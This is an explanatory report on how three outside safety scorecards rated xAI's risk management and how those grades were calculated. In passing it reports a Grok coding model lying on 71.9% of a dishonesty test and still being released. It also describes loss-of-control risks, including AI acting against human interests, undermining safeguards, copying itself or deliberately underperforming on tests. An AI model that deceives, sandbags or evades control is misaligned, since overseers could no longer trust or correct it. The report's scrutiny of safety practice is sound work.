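# External safety scorecards' ratings of xAI and xAI's response

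## Who grades xAI's safety practices, and what is there to grade?

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It makes Grok, a family of large language models that people use through a chatbot, through the social media platform X and through an interface for software developers. Three outside scorecards have assessed how well xAI handles the dangers of those models: the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, SaferAI's risk-management ratings and a website called AI Lab Watch. None of them has any legal power over the company. They depend heavily on what xAI chooses to publish, and until August 2025 that was very little.

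### The company

Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company, at the start of February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). On 6 May he wrote on X that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company" and become SpaceXAI, according to Bernama's *Musk Says xAI to No Longer Operate as Separate Company* (2026). The combined business listed its shares on the Nasdaq in June. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) describes the listing as the biggest initial public offering on record. The rebrand became official on 6 July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026).

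"Dissolved" overstates what happened to xAI, at least on paper. A footnote in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) identifies SpaceXAI as a trading name of XAI LLC and treats the two names as interchangeable. The safety policy that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June is also written in the name of "xAI LLC". The graders still used the old name in July 2026, so "xAI" refers throughout to the company both before and after the change.

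xAI is a frontier developer, meaning a company whose models are at or near the highest current level of capability. When it released Grok 4.6 in August 2026, the model scored about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests, and just behind Anthropic's Fable 5 Max. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reported those scores, along with the view of a portfolio manager who did not think that Musk's company had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. Either way, xAI is close enough to the front for its graders to compare it with those two and not with small start-ups.

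### The three scorecards

The AI Safety Index assesses a company's overall conduct. In the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six domains, which range from risk assessment to preparedness for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, has published four editions, in November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026.

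SaferAI rates only risk management, and it focuses on a company's written plan for keeping risks acceptable. *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, a TechCrunch article of 13 May 2025, describes SaferAI as a nonprofit that aims to make AI labs more accountable. SaferAI had already rated xAI by then.

AI Lab Watch is the smallest of the three. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, launched the site in 2024. He listed the actions he thinks an AI company should take to avert extreme risks and gave companies points for the ones they had taken.

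These differences matter when comparing the results. A company that publishes a much better plan could improve its SaferAI rating without changing anything else. The same plan would raise only part of its Index grade, because the Index panel also considers how the company tests its models, what harm its products already do and whether staff can safely report problems. On a points list, the plan would earn points only if it contained items on the list.

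All three are outsiders who cannot observe xAI's practices directly. The Future of Life Institute sends each company a questionnaire, the company survey, about matters that companies rarely make public, such as whistleblower protections, but answering is voluntary. If a company does not answer, the panel has to rely on public evidence, a large part of which is the company's own safety documents.

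### What the graders read

The central document is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and reduce severe risks from its models. Most frameworks have an if-then form. Under Meta's 2025 framework, for example, if a model reached the critical risk level and Meta could not bring the risk down, Meta would stop developing it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy, including xAI.

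Many of these companies had promised to write a safety framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, and four more have joined since, by METR's count. Signatories pledged to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. xAI was a signatory, so it had pledged to explain in writing how it would identify severe risks from Grok and what it would do about them. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty, so a company that failed to keep its promise faced only criticism.

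An if-then policy needs a threshold, a stated level of capability or risk at which the company says it will act. xAI states some of its thresholds as numbers, which is unusual. In its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) said it would deploy a model only if the model lied on fewer than half of the questions in a dishonesty test called MASK. The test puts a model in a situation where lying would be useful, asks it separately what it believes, and counts how often the two answers clash. Grok 4 scored 43%, under the limit. A coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, scored 71.9%, but xAI released it a week after publishing an earlier framework with the same limit, as the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out. xAI's stated reasons were that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that it did not expect people to use a coding tool as a general assistant.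 The release shows why graders ask what happens after a model crosses a threshold as well as whether a threshold exists.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports one on virology, the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of practical questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Human experts score 22.1%. On the text-only questions, Grok 4 scored 60% through the developer interface and 71% in the consumer version. xAI switched off the model's safeguards for this test to measure Grok 4's knowledge rather than its willingness to share it. As xAI notes, a high score therefore does not prove that the product on sale is dangerous. It does mean that the product's safety depends heavily on its safeguards, and xAI gave Grok 4's biology results as its reason for adding filters against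 bioweapons questions.

The result of such a test also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full capabilities. A model that performs badly because nobody gave it the right tools or enough attempts will look safer than it is. METR found an intention to elicit full capabilities in seven of the twelve frameworks, but not in xAI's.

Companies publish results like these in a model card, which some call a system card. It is released with a model and describes the model's tests, limits and safeguards. Grok 4's card is seven pages long before the references. Besides the virology scores, it reports that Grok 4 almost never answered requests for help with serious crimes once xAI had added its safeguards. A card is useful evidence, but the company writes it and picks the tests. For the result on serious crimes, xAI also wrote the requests and had another model grade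 the answers.

### xAI's documents and the dates of the gradings

The list below gives xAI's safety documents and the gradings in date order. The document dates come from xAI's title pages or file names.

- November 2024: first AI Safety Index. xAI has no safety framework.
- 10 February 2025: xAI (2025) issues a draft Risk Management Framework.
- 13 May 2025: TechCrunch cites SaferAI's rating of xAI. The draft is still the company's only framework.
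- July 2025: Summer 2025 Index. Again, only the draft exists.
- 20 August 2025: xAI (2025) completes the Risk Management Framework. xAI gives the Grok 4 model card the same date.
- 26 August 2025: xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025).
- 19 September 2025: xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025).
- 17 November 2025: xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).
- December 2025: Winter 2025 Index. The August framework and the first three cards exist in good time. The Grok 4.1 card probably came too late for the panel to use.
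- 30 December 2025: xAI updates the policy under a new name, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework.
- 7 April 2026: xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).
- 3 June 2026: the Future of Life Institute stops collecting evidence for the Summer 2026 Index, which appears in July. The December framework and the cards up to Grok 4.20 exist.
- 30 June 2026: a rewritten Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework from xAI takes effect.
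- 14 July 2026: SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.5.
- 12 August 2026: SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), with a revision on 17 August that corrects several test results.

The list may be incomplete for spring 2026. Microsoft sells access to other companies' models, and its catalogue page for *Grok 4.3* refers customers to an xAI card for that model too.

The 2025 draft technically met the Seoul deadline but did little more. xAI wrote that it expected the policy to apply to "future models not currently in development", which excluded every version of Grok then available. It also promised an updated version within three months, by 10 May, but the TechCrunch article reported that the day had passed without any acknowledgement on xAI's official channels. The final text came a little over three months late. Graders who assessed xAI in the first half of 2025 were therefore evaluating a draft that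 covered only future models.

Grok 4 went on sale in that gap. Microsoft's *Grok 4* page gives its release date as 9 July 2025, and eight days later Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released it without a system card. xAI had said it ran internal evaluations but gave no details. Fortune's report makes it unlikely that a card was available at launch, although the existing card is marked "last updated" and so may have had an earlier version. Customers therefore had the model for up to six weeks before they could read its safety results.

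Later cards came faster. Grok 4.5 launched on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), six days before the date on its card, and Grok 4.6's card is dated the day the model launched. Grok 4's card is almost entirely about safety, whereas SpaceXAI says the Grok 4.5 card's primary purpose is to detail what the model can do. Its section on cyberattacks begins on page 14, after coding, office work and web search. xAI's *Trust & Safety* page now says that the company publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models, which is a fair description of recent releases but not of Grok 4's first weeks.

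The frameworks, by contrast, changed because the law began to require them. xAI wrote the December 2025 version to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53), which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework. The act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. The June 2026 version takes its terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Having a framework therefore earns xAI less credit in 2026 than it would have in 2024, when publishing one was voluntary.

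Another limit of the most recent Index grade is that it covers xAI only as it stood at the beginning of June. The June 2026 framework took effect 27 days after the institute stopped collecting evidence, and the cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 came later still. The panel might or might not have given the same low grade if it had read those documents.

The table gives xAI's headline results. AI Lab Watch has no row because Stein-Perlman kept a running score on a website instead of issuing dated editions.

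| Scorecard | Date | xAI's headline result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index 2024 | November 2024 | D- |
| SaferAI rating | Reported May 2025 | "Very weak" |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2025 | July 2025 | D |
| AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 | December 2025 | D, fourth of eight companies |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | July 2026 | F, seventh of nine companies |

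## How did xAI's grade in the AI Safety Index go from D- to F?

xAI's score went up before it went down. On the Index's scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F nothing, the company scored 0.75 in the first edition, 1.23 in July 2025, 1.17 in December 2025 and 0.65 in July 2026. The first and last of those scores are only a tenth of a point apart, but the line between a D- and an F runs between them. The bigger event is the drop after December 2025, when xAI lost 44% of its score in a single edition. How much that drop means depends on how the Future of Life Institute gets from a pile of documents to a letter.

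### How the institute arrives at a grade

To choose companies for the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute looked at the 11 April standings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and at which companies were still investing in frontier models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The institute does not consider safety when selecting companies. xAI has appeared in every edition.

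The next step is to settle the indicators, the topics on which the institute gathers evidence. The July 2026 edition has 37 of them in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): the tests a company has actually run on its flagship models, and whether outsiders took part in or checked them.
- Current Harms (9): results on safety benchmarks, protection of users' data, known incidents and military use.
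- Safety Frameworks (4): how well the company's published framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks.
- Existential Safety (4): the company's strategy, internal controls and research for keeping far more capable AI under control, and its support for outside research.
- Governance & Accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its protections for whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10): what the company discloses, which voluntary codes it has joined and how it deals with lawmakers.

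For each domain, the institute's staff compile a grading sheet of their findings on every indicator for every company. The sheets highlight any answers to the company survey, which had 35 questions in the July 2026 edition. The institute acknowledges that it had to assume official reports were truthful.

The sheets went to the reviewers on 3 June 2026, the day evidence collection closed. According to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, the seven reviewers were volunteers. Most are professors. They graded the domains that matched their expertise, giving each company a single letter per domain. They did not have to score individual indicators, and the institute set no weights. One reviewer might therefore treat a missing whistleblower policy as decisive, while another might care more about the company's legal structure.

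The Future of Life Institute asks reviewers to grade companies against descriptions of each grade, not against each other, so in principle the whole industry could fail. In the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), an F in Risk Assessment meant that a company "has not seriously engaged in risk assessment". A D meant that its assessments were too weak to gauge the level of risk, and a C meant a serious effort with notable limitations.

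The institute converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers, averages them to get a score for each domain, and then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it contains. If the reviewers weighed the indicators within a domain equally, each of the four governance indicators would count for 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten information-sharing indicators for 1/60.

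Individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company's D came from reviewers who agreed or from reviewers who split between C and F. But xAI scored exactly zero for Risk Assessment in 2024, which is possible only if every reviewer who graded that domain gave it an F.

### xAI's results in the four editions

The table combines the scorecards in the four reports. The institute's website lists the first edition under November 2024, but the report is dated 11 December. Some domain names have changed slightly, and the table uses the current ones.

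| | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | D- | D | D | F |
| Overall score | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Rank | 5th of 6 | 4th of 7 | 4th of 8 | 7th of 9 |
| Risk Assessment | F (0) | F | D | D- |
| Current Harms | D (1.00) | D+ | F | F |
| Safety Frameworks | F (0.35) | D+ | D+ | D |
| Existential Safety | F (0.35) | F | F | F |
| Governance & Accountability | F (0.57) | C- | D | F |
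| Information Sharing | C (2.23) | C+ | C | D |
| Evidence closed | 27 Nov 2024 | 24 June 2025 | 8 Nov 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

xAI's 2024 scores in the six domains add up to 4.50, which averages to the published 0.75. About half of that total came from its 2.23 in what the institute then called Transparency & Communication. That was the best score of any company in the domain that year, well ahead of Anthropic's 1.63. Reviewers liked xAI's support for SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. xAI had also answered the institute's survey, and companies that did not engage with it lost a grade step in that domain.

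By July 2025 xAI's score had risen by 0.48 points. It had a draft safety framework by then, and its grade for Safety Frameworks rose from F to D+. Its Governance grade rose further, from F to C-, but some of that gain may have come from a change in where the Future of Life Institute counted lobbying on safety laws. The institute counted it under Transparency & Communication in 2024 and under Governance in summer 2025, and by the winter edition it had put policy engagement under Information Sharing. xAI's governance grades in those three editions were F, C- and D, so its highest came when lobbying counted towards it. Lobbying was also one of the few things for which the first panel had praised xAI. The timing could still be a coincidence, since nobody outside the panel can see how each reviewer weighed the evidence.

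xAI's December 2025 score of 1.17 was close to its July score, but some of its category grades changed. Risk Assessment rose from F to D once reviewers had model cards to read, while Current Harms fell from D+ to F. The July reviewers had finished scoring before xAI released Grok 4, so the December edition was the first in which the model could affect the result.

Between the first edition and the latest, xAI improved in the two domains that depend most on its safety documents, rising from zero to a D- in Risk Assessment and from 0.35 to a D in Safety Frameworks. Those gains added at least 1.35 points before the total was divided by six, but lower grades in Information Sharing and Current Harms outweighed them.

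### Working the July 2026 sum

Anyone who tries to check the latest score from the scorecard will get the wrong answer. xAI's six letters in July 2026 were D-, F, D, F, F and D. On the institute's scale a D- is worth 0.7 and a D is worth 1.0, which gives:

(0.7 + 0 + 1.0 + 0 + 0 + 1.0) ÷ 6 = 2.7 ÷ 6 = 0.45

For the published score of 0.65 to be right, the six domain scores must add up to about 3.9, which is 1.2 points more than the letter grades add up to.

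The explanation is that the institute rounds down when it converts a score to a letter. In the 2024 report, for example, Anthropic scored 2.67 for Risk Assessment and received a C+ because a B- requires 2.7. The same rule fits every overall grade on the four scorecards. The text of the July 2026 report mistakenly gives OpenAI a C+ for a score of 2.28, but the scorecard gives it a C, which follows the rule because a C+ starts at 2.3.

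Each letter therefore stands for a band of scores. A D covers scores from 1.0 to just under 1.3. An F covers a much wider band, from 0 to just under 0.7, because the scale has no step between F and D-. xAI had three Fs, so its scores in those domains could total anywhere from 0 to just under 2.1. Its six letters are compatible with any overall score from 0.45 to just under 0.95, so a reader who had only the letters could not tell whether the company had failed.

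In 2026, xAI's overall score fell 0.05 points short of the 0.70 needed for a D-, a threshold it had cleared by the same margin in 2024. To get a D- in 2026, it needed about 0.3 more points in one domain, or the same total spread over several. At least four reviewers graded each domain in the first edition. If four graded one of xAI's weak domains in 2026, one of them giving it a D+ instead of an F would have been about enough to raise the overall grade to a D-.

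xAI's failure to return the survey could also have made the difference between a D- and an F. Under the 2024 rule, ignoring the survey would have lowered the score in one domain by at least 0.3 points, or 0.05 overall. The July 2026 report describes no such automatic penalty and lists survey engagement as one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. With equal weights, an F instead of an A on that indicator would lower the overall score by 0.07 points. These are rough estimates, because the reviewers did not use equal weights or any other formula. They suggest that a small change in scoring could have raised the F to a D-, but would not have erased the drop from 1.17.

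### Comparison with the other companies

The Future of Life Institute's winter scorecard has scores for eight of the nine companies in the July edition, so readers can see which other companies' scores changed.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
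| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | |

DeepSeek's score fell slightly more than xAI's, and no other company's fell half as much. Only Meta's score rose. Three companies overtook xAI, and two of them, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, did so although their scores fell.

xAI's fourth place in December had been less impressive than it sounds. The five companies from fourth to eighth were all within 0.19 points of each other, and more than 0.9 points separated xAI from Google DeepMind in third. A fall of 0.2 would have put xAI last. If it had kept its 1.17 it would have come fifth in July, because Meta would have passed it anyway. The rank therefore exaggerates how well xAI was doing in December, and the score is the better guide to how far it fell.

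Most of the loss came from two domains, Governance and Information Sharing. Going by letter values, xAI lost a full point in each, falling from D to F in Governance and from C to D in Information Sharing. It also lost 0.3 in Risk Assessment (D to D-) and 0.3 in Safety Frameworks (D+ to D). Current Harms and Existential Safety were Fs both times. The losses total 2.6 points, which lowers the average across the six domains by 0.43. The other 0.09 of the fall must come from decimals that the letter grades leave out.

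### Did the yardstick change?

The institute openly acknowledges that the index changed in several ways. Could those changes alone have lowered xAI's grade from D- to F, without any change at xAI?

Two new indicators in the July edition could account for less than a quarter of the fall in xAI's overall score. One covers major safety incidents and how the company responded, and the other covers military use of AI. Both look unfavourable to xAI, which had a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok and was seeking defence work. But both belong to Current Harms, where xAI already had an F. Even a drop from the top of the F band to zero there would have lowered its overall score by only 0.12 points.

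After the winter edition, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley left the panel and Robert Trager of Oxford joined, while the other six reviewers stayed. If the two who left had been xAI's most generous graders, their departure would have lowered its score, which can't be ruled out because individual grades are confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raises a different concern, that the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share significant worries about advanced AI. That could help explain why no company has scored above a C+, but it is a poor explanation for a drop between two editions graded by mostly the same people.

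Adding Mistral as the ninth company should not have affected xAI's grade, because reviewers assess companies against fixed descriptions of each grade. Mistral came last, so its addition did not change xAI's rank either.

It is harder to rule out that the reviewers became stricter with companies that disclose little. Governance offers the best evidence because its four indicators stayed the same. Between December and July, Z.ai and DeepSeek also fell from D to F in that domain, and Alibaba Cloud fell from D+ to D-. It would be odd if governance had deteriorated at four companies at once. The Future of Life Institute writes that these grades were based largely on an absence of evidence for companies in the lower tier, and that the reviewers diverged. Part of xAI's fall in Governance, its largest in any domain, may therefore reflect stricter grading of limited disclosure rather than anything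 new the company did. The pattern is similar in Information Sharing, where six of the eight companies' grades fell, although only DeepSeek's fell as far as xAI's.

On Safety Frameworks, by contrast, Anthropic's and Meta's grades rose, OpenAI's stayed the same, and only Google DeepMind's and xAI's fell among the five companies that have a framework. xAI had replaced its August 2025 framework with the December version in the meantime, so the panel gave the newer document a lower grade. Expectations may have risen here too. In July the reviewers also had summaries of three American state laws on AI safety, including the California act that xAI wrote its December framework to satisfy. The institute told reviewers that the summaries were context, not a grading rule.

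The other seven companies lost 0.11 points on average. If stricter grading caused that entire drop and affected xAI equally, xAI would have scored 0.76, a D-, under the December standard. By this crude correction, stricter grading could explain why xAI got an F instead of a D-, but not most of its fall from 1.17.

Comparisons with 2024 are much less reliable. The institute has since cut the number of indicators from 42 to 37 and moved some of them between domains. Only four of the July 2026 reviewers, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell, were also on the first panel. SaferAI analyzed safety frameworks for the summer 2025 edition, but by July 2026 it was supplying the indicators and evidence for that domain while the institute's panel did the scoring. Given these changes, a difference of 0.10 points over a year and a half is too small to interpret, and xAI's D- in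 2024 and F in 2026 are best read as roughly the same result. Meta got an F in 2024 with the same score xAI has now, and has since doubled its score and moved up to fourth place.

The F was still xAI's latest grade in early October 2026, as the institute had not published a newer edition. The institute describes the Index as biannual, and two of the four reports came out in December, so the next could appear around the end of the year.

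## Why does SaferAI rate xAI's risk management as very weak?

SaferAI marks xAI down mostly for what its safety framework leaves out. In SaferAI's study of twelve companies' frameworks, xAI scored 16% and got zero on 36 of the 65 criteria. It came last on plans for reducing risk but was above the median at identifying and analysing risks. Scores were generally low, with a median of 18%.

### How SaferAI turns a policy into a percentage

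Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain the method and give the reason for each score. They did the work at SaferAI, and they judge AI companies by practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their 65 criteria fall under four headings, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification: which dangers the company considers, how it looks for unknown ones, and whether it has worked out how each could lead to harm.
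- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company will accept, and which measurable signs would show that it is near the limit.
- Risk treatment: security, safeguards against misuse, measures against loss of control, and checks that all of these keep working.
- Risk governance: who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

SaferAI counts only the commitments in a company's framework. It gives no credit for a good test reported in a model card, because the card describes one model at one moment, while commitments in the framework remain in force. SaferAI also wanted to avoid favouring large companies that publish more.

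Each criterion gets one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the company does not mention the subject, and 50% means it covers the subject moderately well but leaves important gaps. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". One researcher scored the first three headings, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

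One of SaferAI's criteria concerns risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. For full marks, a company must state its tolerance, at least in words, for every kind of risk it covers. xAI wrote that it focuses on requests with a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of causing more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. SaferAI gave xAI 50% because it credited those figures but found no equivalent for loss of control, the other kind of risk in xAI's framework.

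That criterion is a third of the marks for defining a tolerance. Defining one is 80% of the marks for setting a tolerance, which is 35% of risk analysis and evaluation, which is a quarter of the total. So xAI's half marks contribute:

0.50 × 1/3 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0117

That is about 1.2 percentage points of the overall score. Meta got 75% on the same criterion because it describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. Matching Meta would add 0.6 points to xAI's score, so a company can't raise its score much with one well-written paragraph.

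### xAI's scores since 2024

xAI scored 0 out of 5 and came last of six companies in SaferAI's first ratings, which Chow (2024), in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, reported on 2 October 2024. Anthropic led with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate", and TIME reported that Meta and Mistral were in the "very weak" group too. At that time SaferAI accepted any public document as evidence, including system cards and research papers. xAI had no safety framework, and nothing else it had published earned it a point.

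By July 2025, SaferAI was scoring only the frameworks and had switched to 65 criteria and percentage scores, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes. xAI, whose only framework at the time was the February draft, got 18%. Anthropic had the highest score, at only 35%, according to MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025).

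The change of method makes the two scores hard to compare exactly, but xAI clearly improved. It had no framework in 2024, so it would have scored zero under the new method as well. Its score rose to 18% because it wrote one. Even so, the Future of Life Institute summarised the July 2025 ratings in its newsletter as "weak to very weak" at all twelve companies.

The twelve-framework study followed in December 2025, and SaferAI has since revised it. The revised version, which cites web pages accessed in March 2026, gives xAI a score of 16%, tied with NVIDIA for eighth place. SaferAI based that score on xAI's August 2025 framework, although one of the supporting quotations still refers to "this draft risk management framework". xAI has since replaced the August framework twice, so the score does not cover its current policy.

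xAI's score fell by two points between its February draft and the final version in August. Stelling and colleagues compared the two and found that xAI had weakened several promises. In the draft, xAI committed to having its safeguards tested by outside red teams, who attack a system to find its flaws. In the final version, xAI wrote only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency to "we may notify". The researchers therefore lowered xAI's scores for outside checks, incident response and information sharing.

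Some of the two-point drop may instead be due to differences in scoring. Anthropic and Meta each lost a point between July 2025 and the revised study, though SaferAI doesn't list either among the companies that changed their frameworks in that time.

The table compares xAI with the other eleven companies. The last column shows what SaferAI calls the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it matched the best scorer on each criterion.

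| Heading | xAI | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 22% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 5% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 16% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 16% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

With a median score for risk treatment, xAI would have had 20% overall, the same as Google DeepMind.

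### Risk identification

xAI divides the dangers of its models into malicious use and loss of control. Malicious use covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons. Loss of control covers cases in which an AI system acts against human interests and people cannot stop it.

The best part of the framework is its account of how someone might use Grok to make a biological or chemical weapon. xAI lists five steps at which it stops the model from giving detailed help: planning an attack, getting round controls on supplies, obtaining dangerous materials, understanding how to alter a pathogen, and carrying out the laboratory work. It developed the list with SecureBio, RAND, the US standards agency NIST and the engineering-biology consortium EBRC. Stelling and colleagues call this the industry's leading practice. xAI and Meta share the highest score, 50%, for publishing such risk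 models.

SaferAI gave only half marks because the list reads more like a set of intervention points than a chain of causes leading to harm. The list also covers only one route to one kind of disaster. xAI offers no equivalent for loss of control, writing that such scenarios are "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". SaferAI says xAI still needs to model them for its risk management to be adequate.

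xAI is right that nobody can describe the path to losing control of an AI as confidently as the steps for culturing a virus. But OpenAI has at least broken the problem into parts in its framework. It separates long-range autonomy from an AI copying itself, undermining its safeguards or deliberately doing badly on tests. xAI gets only as far as naming two tendencies that could make matters worse, deception and sycophancy.

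xAI scored zero for explaining why it leaves out other risks that researchers often discuss, such as mass persuasion and AI that automates AI research. It does mention tracking how much of its own code its models write, but SaferAI did not consider that a system for managing the risk. It also scored zero for having a way to discover unknown risks, like eight of its peers. The other three got no more than 10%.

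### Risk analysis and evaluation

SaferAI wants companies to set one threshold for a model's capabilities and another for the company's protections, and to require that the protections meet the second if a model reaches the first. For example, a company might decide that once a model gives beginners real help with a bioweapon, attempts to get round its safeguards must fail more than 99% of the time.

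None of the twelve companies does this fully. xAI scored 25% for describing its risk thresholds in words and 10% for putting numbers on them. It scored zero for numerical thresholds on its protections against misuse and model theft.

xAI sets an exact limit on how often a model may lie in the MASK test, but this doesn't meet SaferAI's criterion, which requires a number for every kind of risk, including weapons and hacking. Stelling and colleagues, citing AI Lab Watch, write that the February draft contained specific thresholds for capabilities, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and that xAI removed them from the August version. In August xAI pointed instead to outside tests in which its models were less capable than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks.

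xAI gave no clear reason for weakening its commitments, so outsiders can't tell whether it removed the thresholds because they measured danger poorly or because they were inconvenient. A company that learns a test is a poor guide to real danger should change it, so the removal doesn't by itself show that xAI became less careful.

xAI does better on stopping work when its protections are inadequate. It scored 50%, level with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta at the top of the field. That says more about the field than about xAI, whose actual promise is that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". SaferAI itself calls this wording heavily hedged.

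SaferAI also miscalculated its subtotal for xAI's risk thresholds. It lists 21%, but the three scores that make it up average about 16% using SaferAI's stated weights. Correcting the error would lower xAI's overall score by roughly a quarter of a percentage point, and the score would still round to 16%.

### Risk treatment

xAI scored zero on 16 of the 21 criteria under this heading and no more than 25% on the other five.

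xAI states that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards" to protect its models from theft. SaferAI gave that statement zero because xAI does not specify the standards. Amazon, which scored 74%, devotes almost three pages to its security and names the encryption standards it uses. xAI may well have good security too, but the score measures only the security it has committed to in writing, so this is one of the easiest gaps for the company to close.

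xAI is more specific about misuse. AI-powered filters watch users' conversations for the restricted biological and chemical topics and respond with a short refusal. It scored 25% for defining safeguards like these and 10% for evidence that they are good enough. SaferAI's main complaint is that xAI does not tie particular safeguards to particular levels of capability. A reader of the framework can learn that Grok has filters, but not what xAI would add if the next model were twice as good at virology.

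xAI calls loss of control one of the "most salient risks" in the public mind, yet it scored zero on all three criteria for measures that would prevent it. The MASK limit can show that a model lies too often. It is not a plan for making the model honest, or for containing one that isn't. Other companies also struggle here, with a median of 6%, and nobody yet has a proven method. Even so, OpenAI reached 30% by setting out what it would need to show about a misaligned model, for example that it cannot carry out tasks on its own.

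xAI also makes no commitment on how often it will test its models. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promises tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold, which earned it 90%. Nor does xAI explain how its testers would match the efforts of a determined attacker. METR found a similar gap.

xAI scored 25% for its promise to share test results. It then released Grok 4 without a model card, which Stelling and colleagues cite to show that scores based on written promises can overrate a company that does not keep them. Whether xAI broke its promise is debatable, since the draft then in force applied only to models not yet in development.

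### Risk governance

SaferAI gave xAI 75% for protecting whistleblowers, who may also report imminent public safety threats to government agencies. xAI received 50% each for the tone its leaders set and for its risk culture, partly because it may survey employees about where AI is heading. Its average for culture is 58%, second only to Anthropic's 63%. xAI also got 75% for telling the public which risks it covers.

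But culture is worth only a tenth of the governance marks. Decision-making, advice, audit and oversight make up 85%, and there xAI has little to show:

- It scored 10% for explaining how it decides whether to release a model. Ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or more.
- It scored 25% for naming the people responsible for particular risks.
- It scored zero for having a senior risk officer, a management risk committee or a board committee that oversees risk.
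- It scored zero for reporting risks to senior management and the board.
- It scored 10% each for internal and external audit. xAI promises to review its own compliance regularly, but does not promise an independent check.

Most of the industry shares some of these gaps. Eight companies' frameworks include no senior risk officer, and only OpenAI and Naver describe strong oversight by a board committee. But xAI ties with Cohere for last place on release decisions.

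### Is SaferAI's standard too high?

No company reaches 50% under any heading. The researchers admit that their benchmark is aspirational and that AI companies have had far less time to develop good practices than airlines or nuclear plants. But an AI company that copied the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median and more than three times xAI's score. Because every promise counted in that total already appears in some company's framework, the figure helps to separate what is hard from what companies have merely not done.

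Nobody has shown that one company could keep all those promises at once, though. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top scorer is outside the five companies that SaferAI regards as leading in capability, and smaller companies may find it easier to promise things they will never have to do. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

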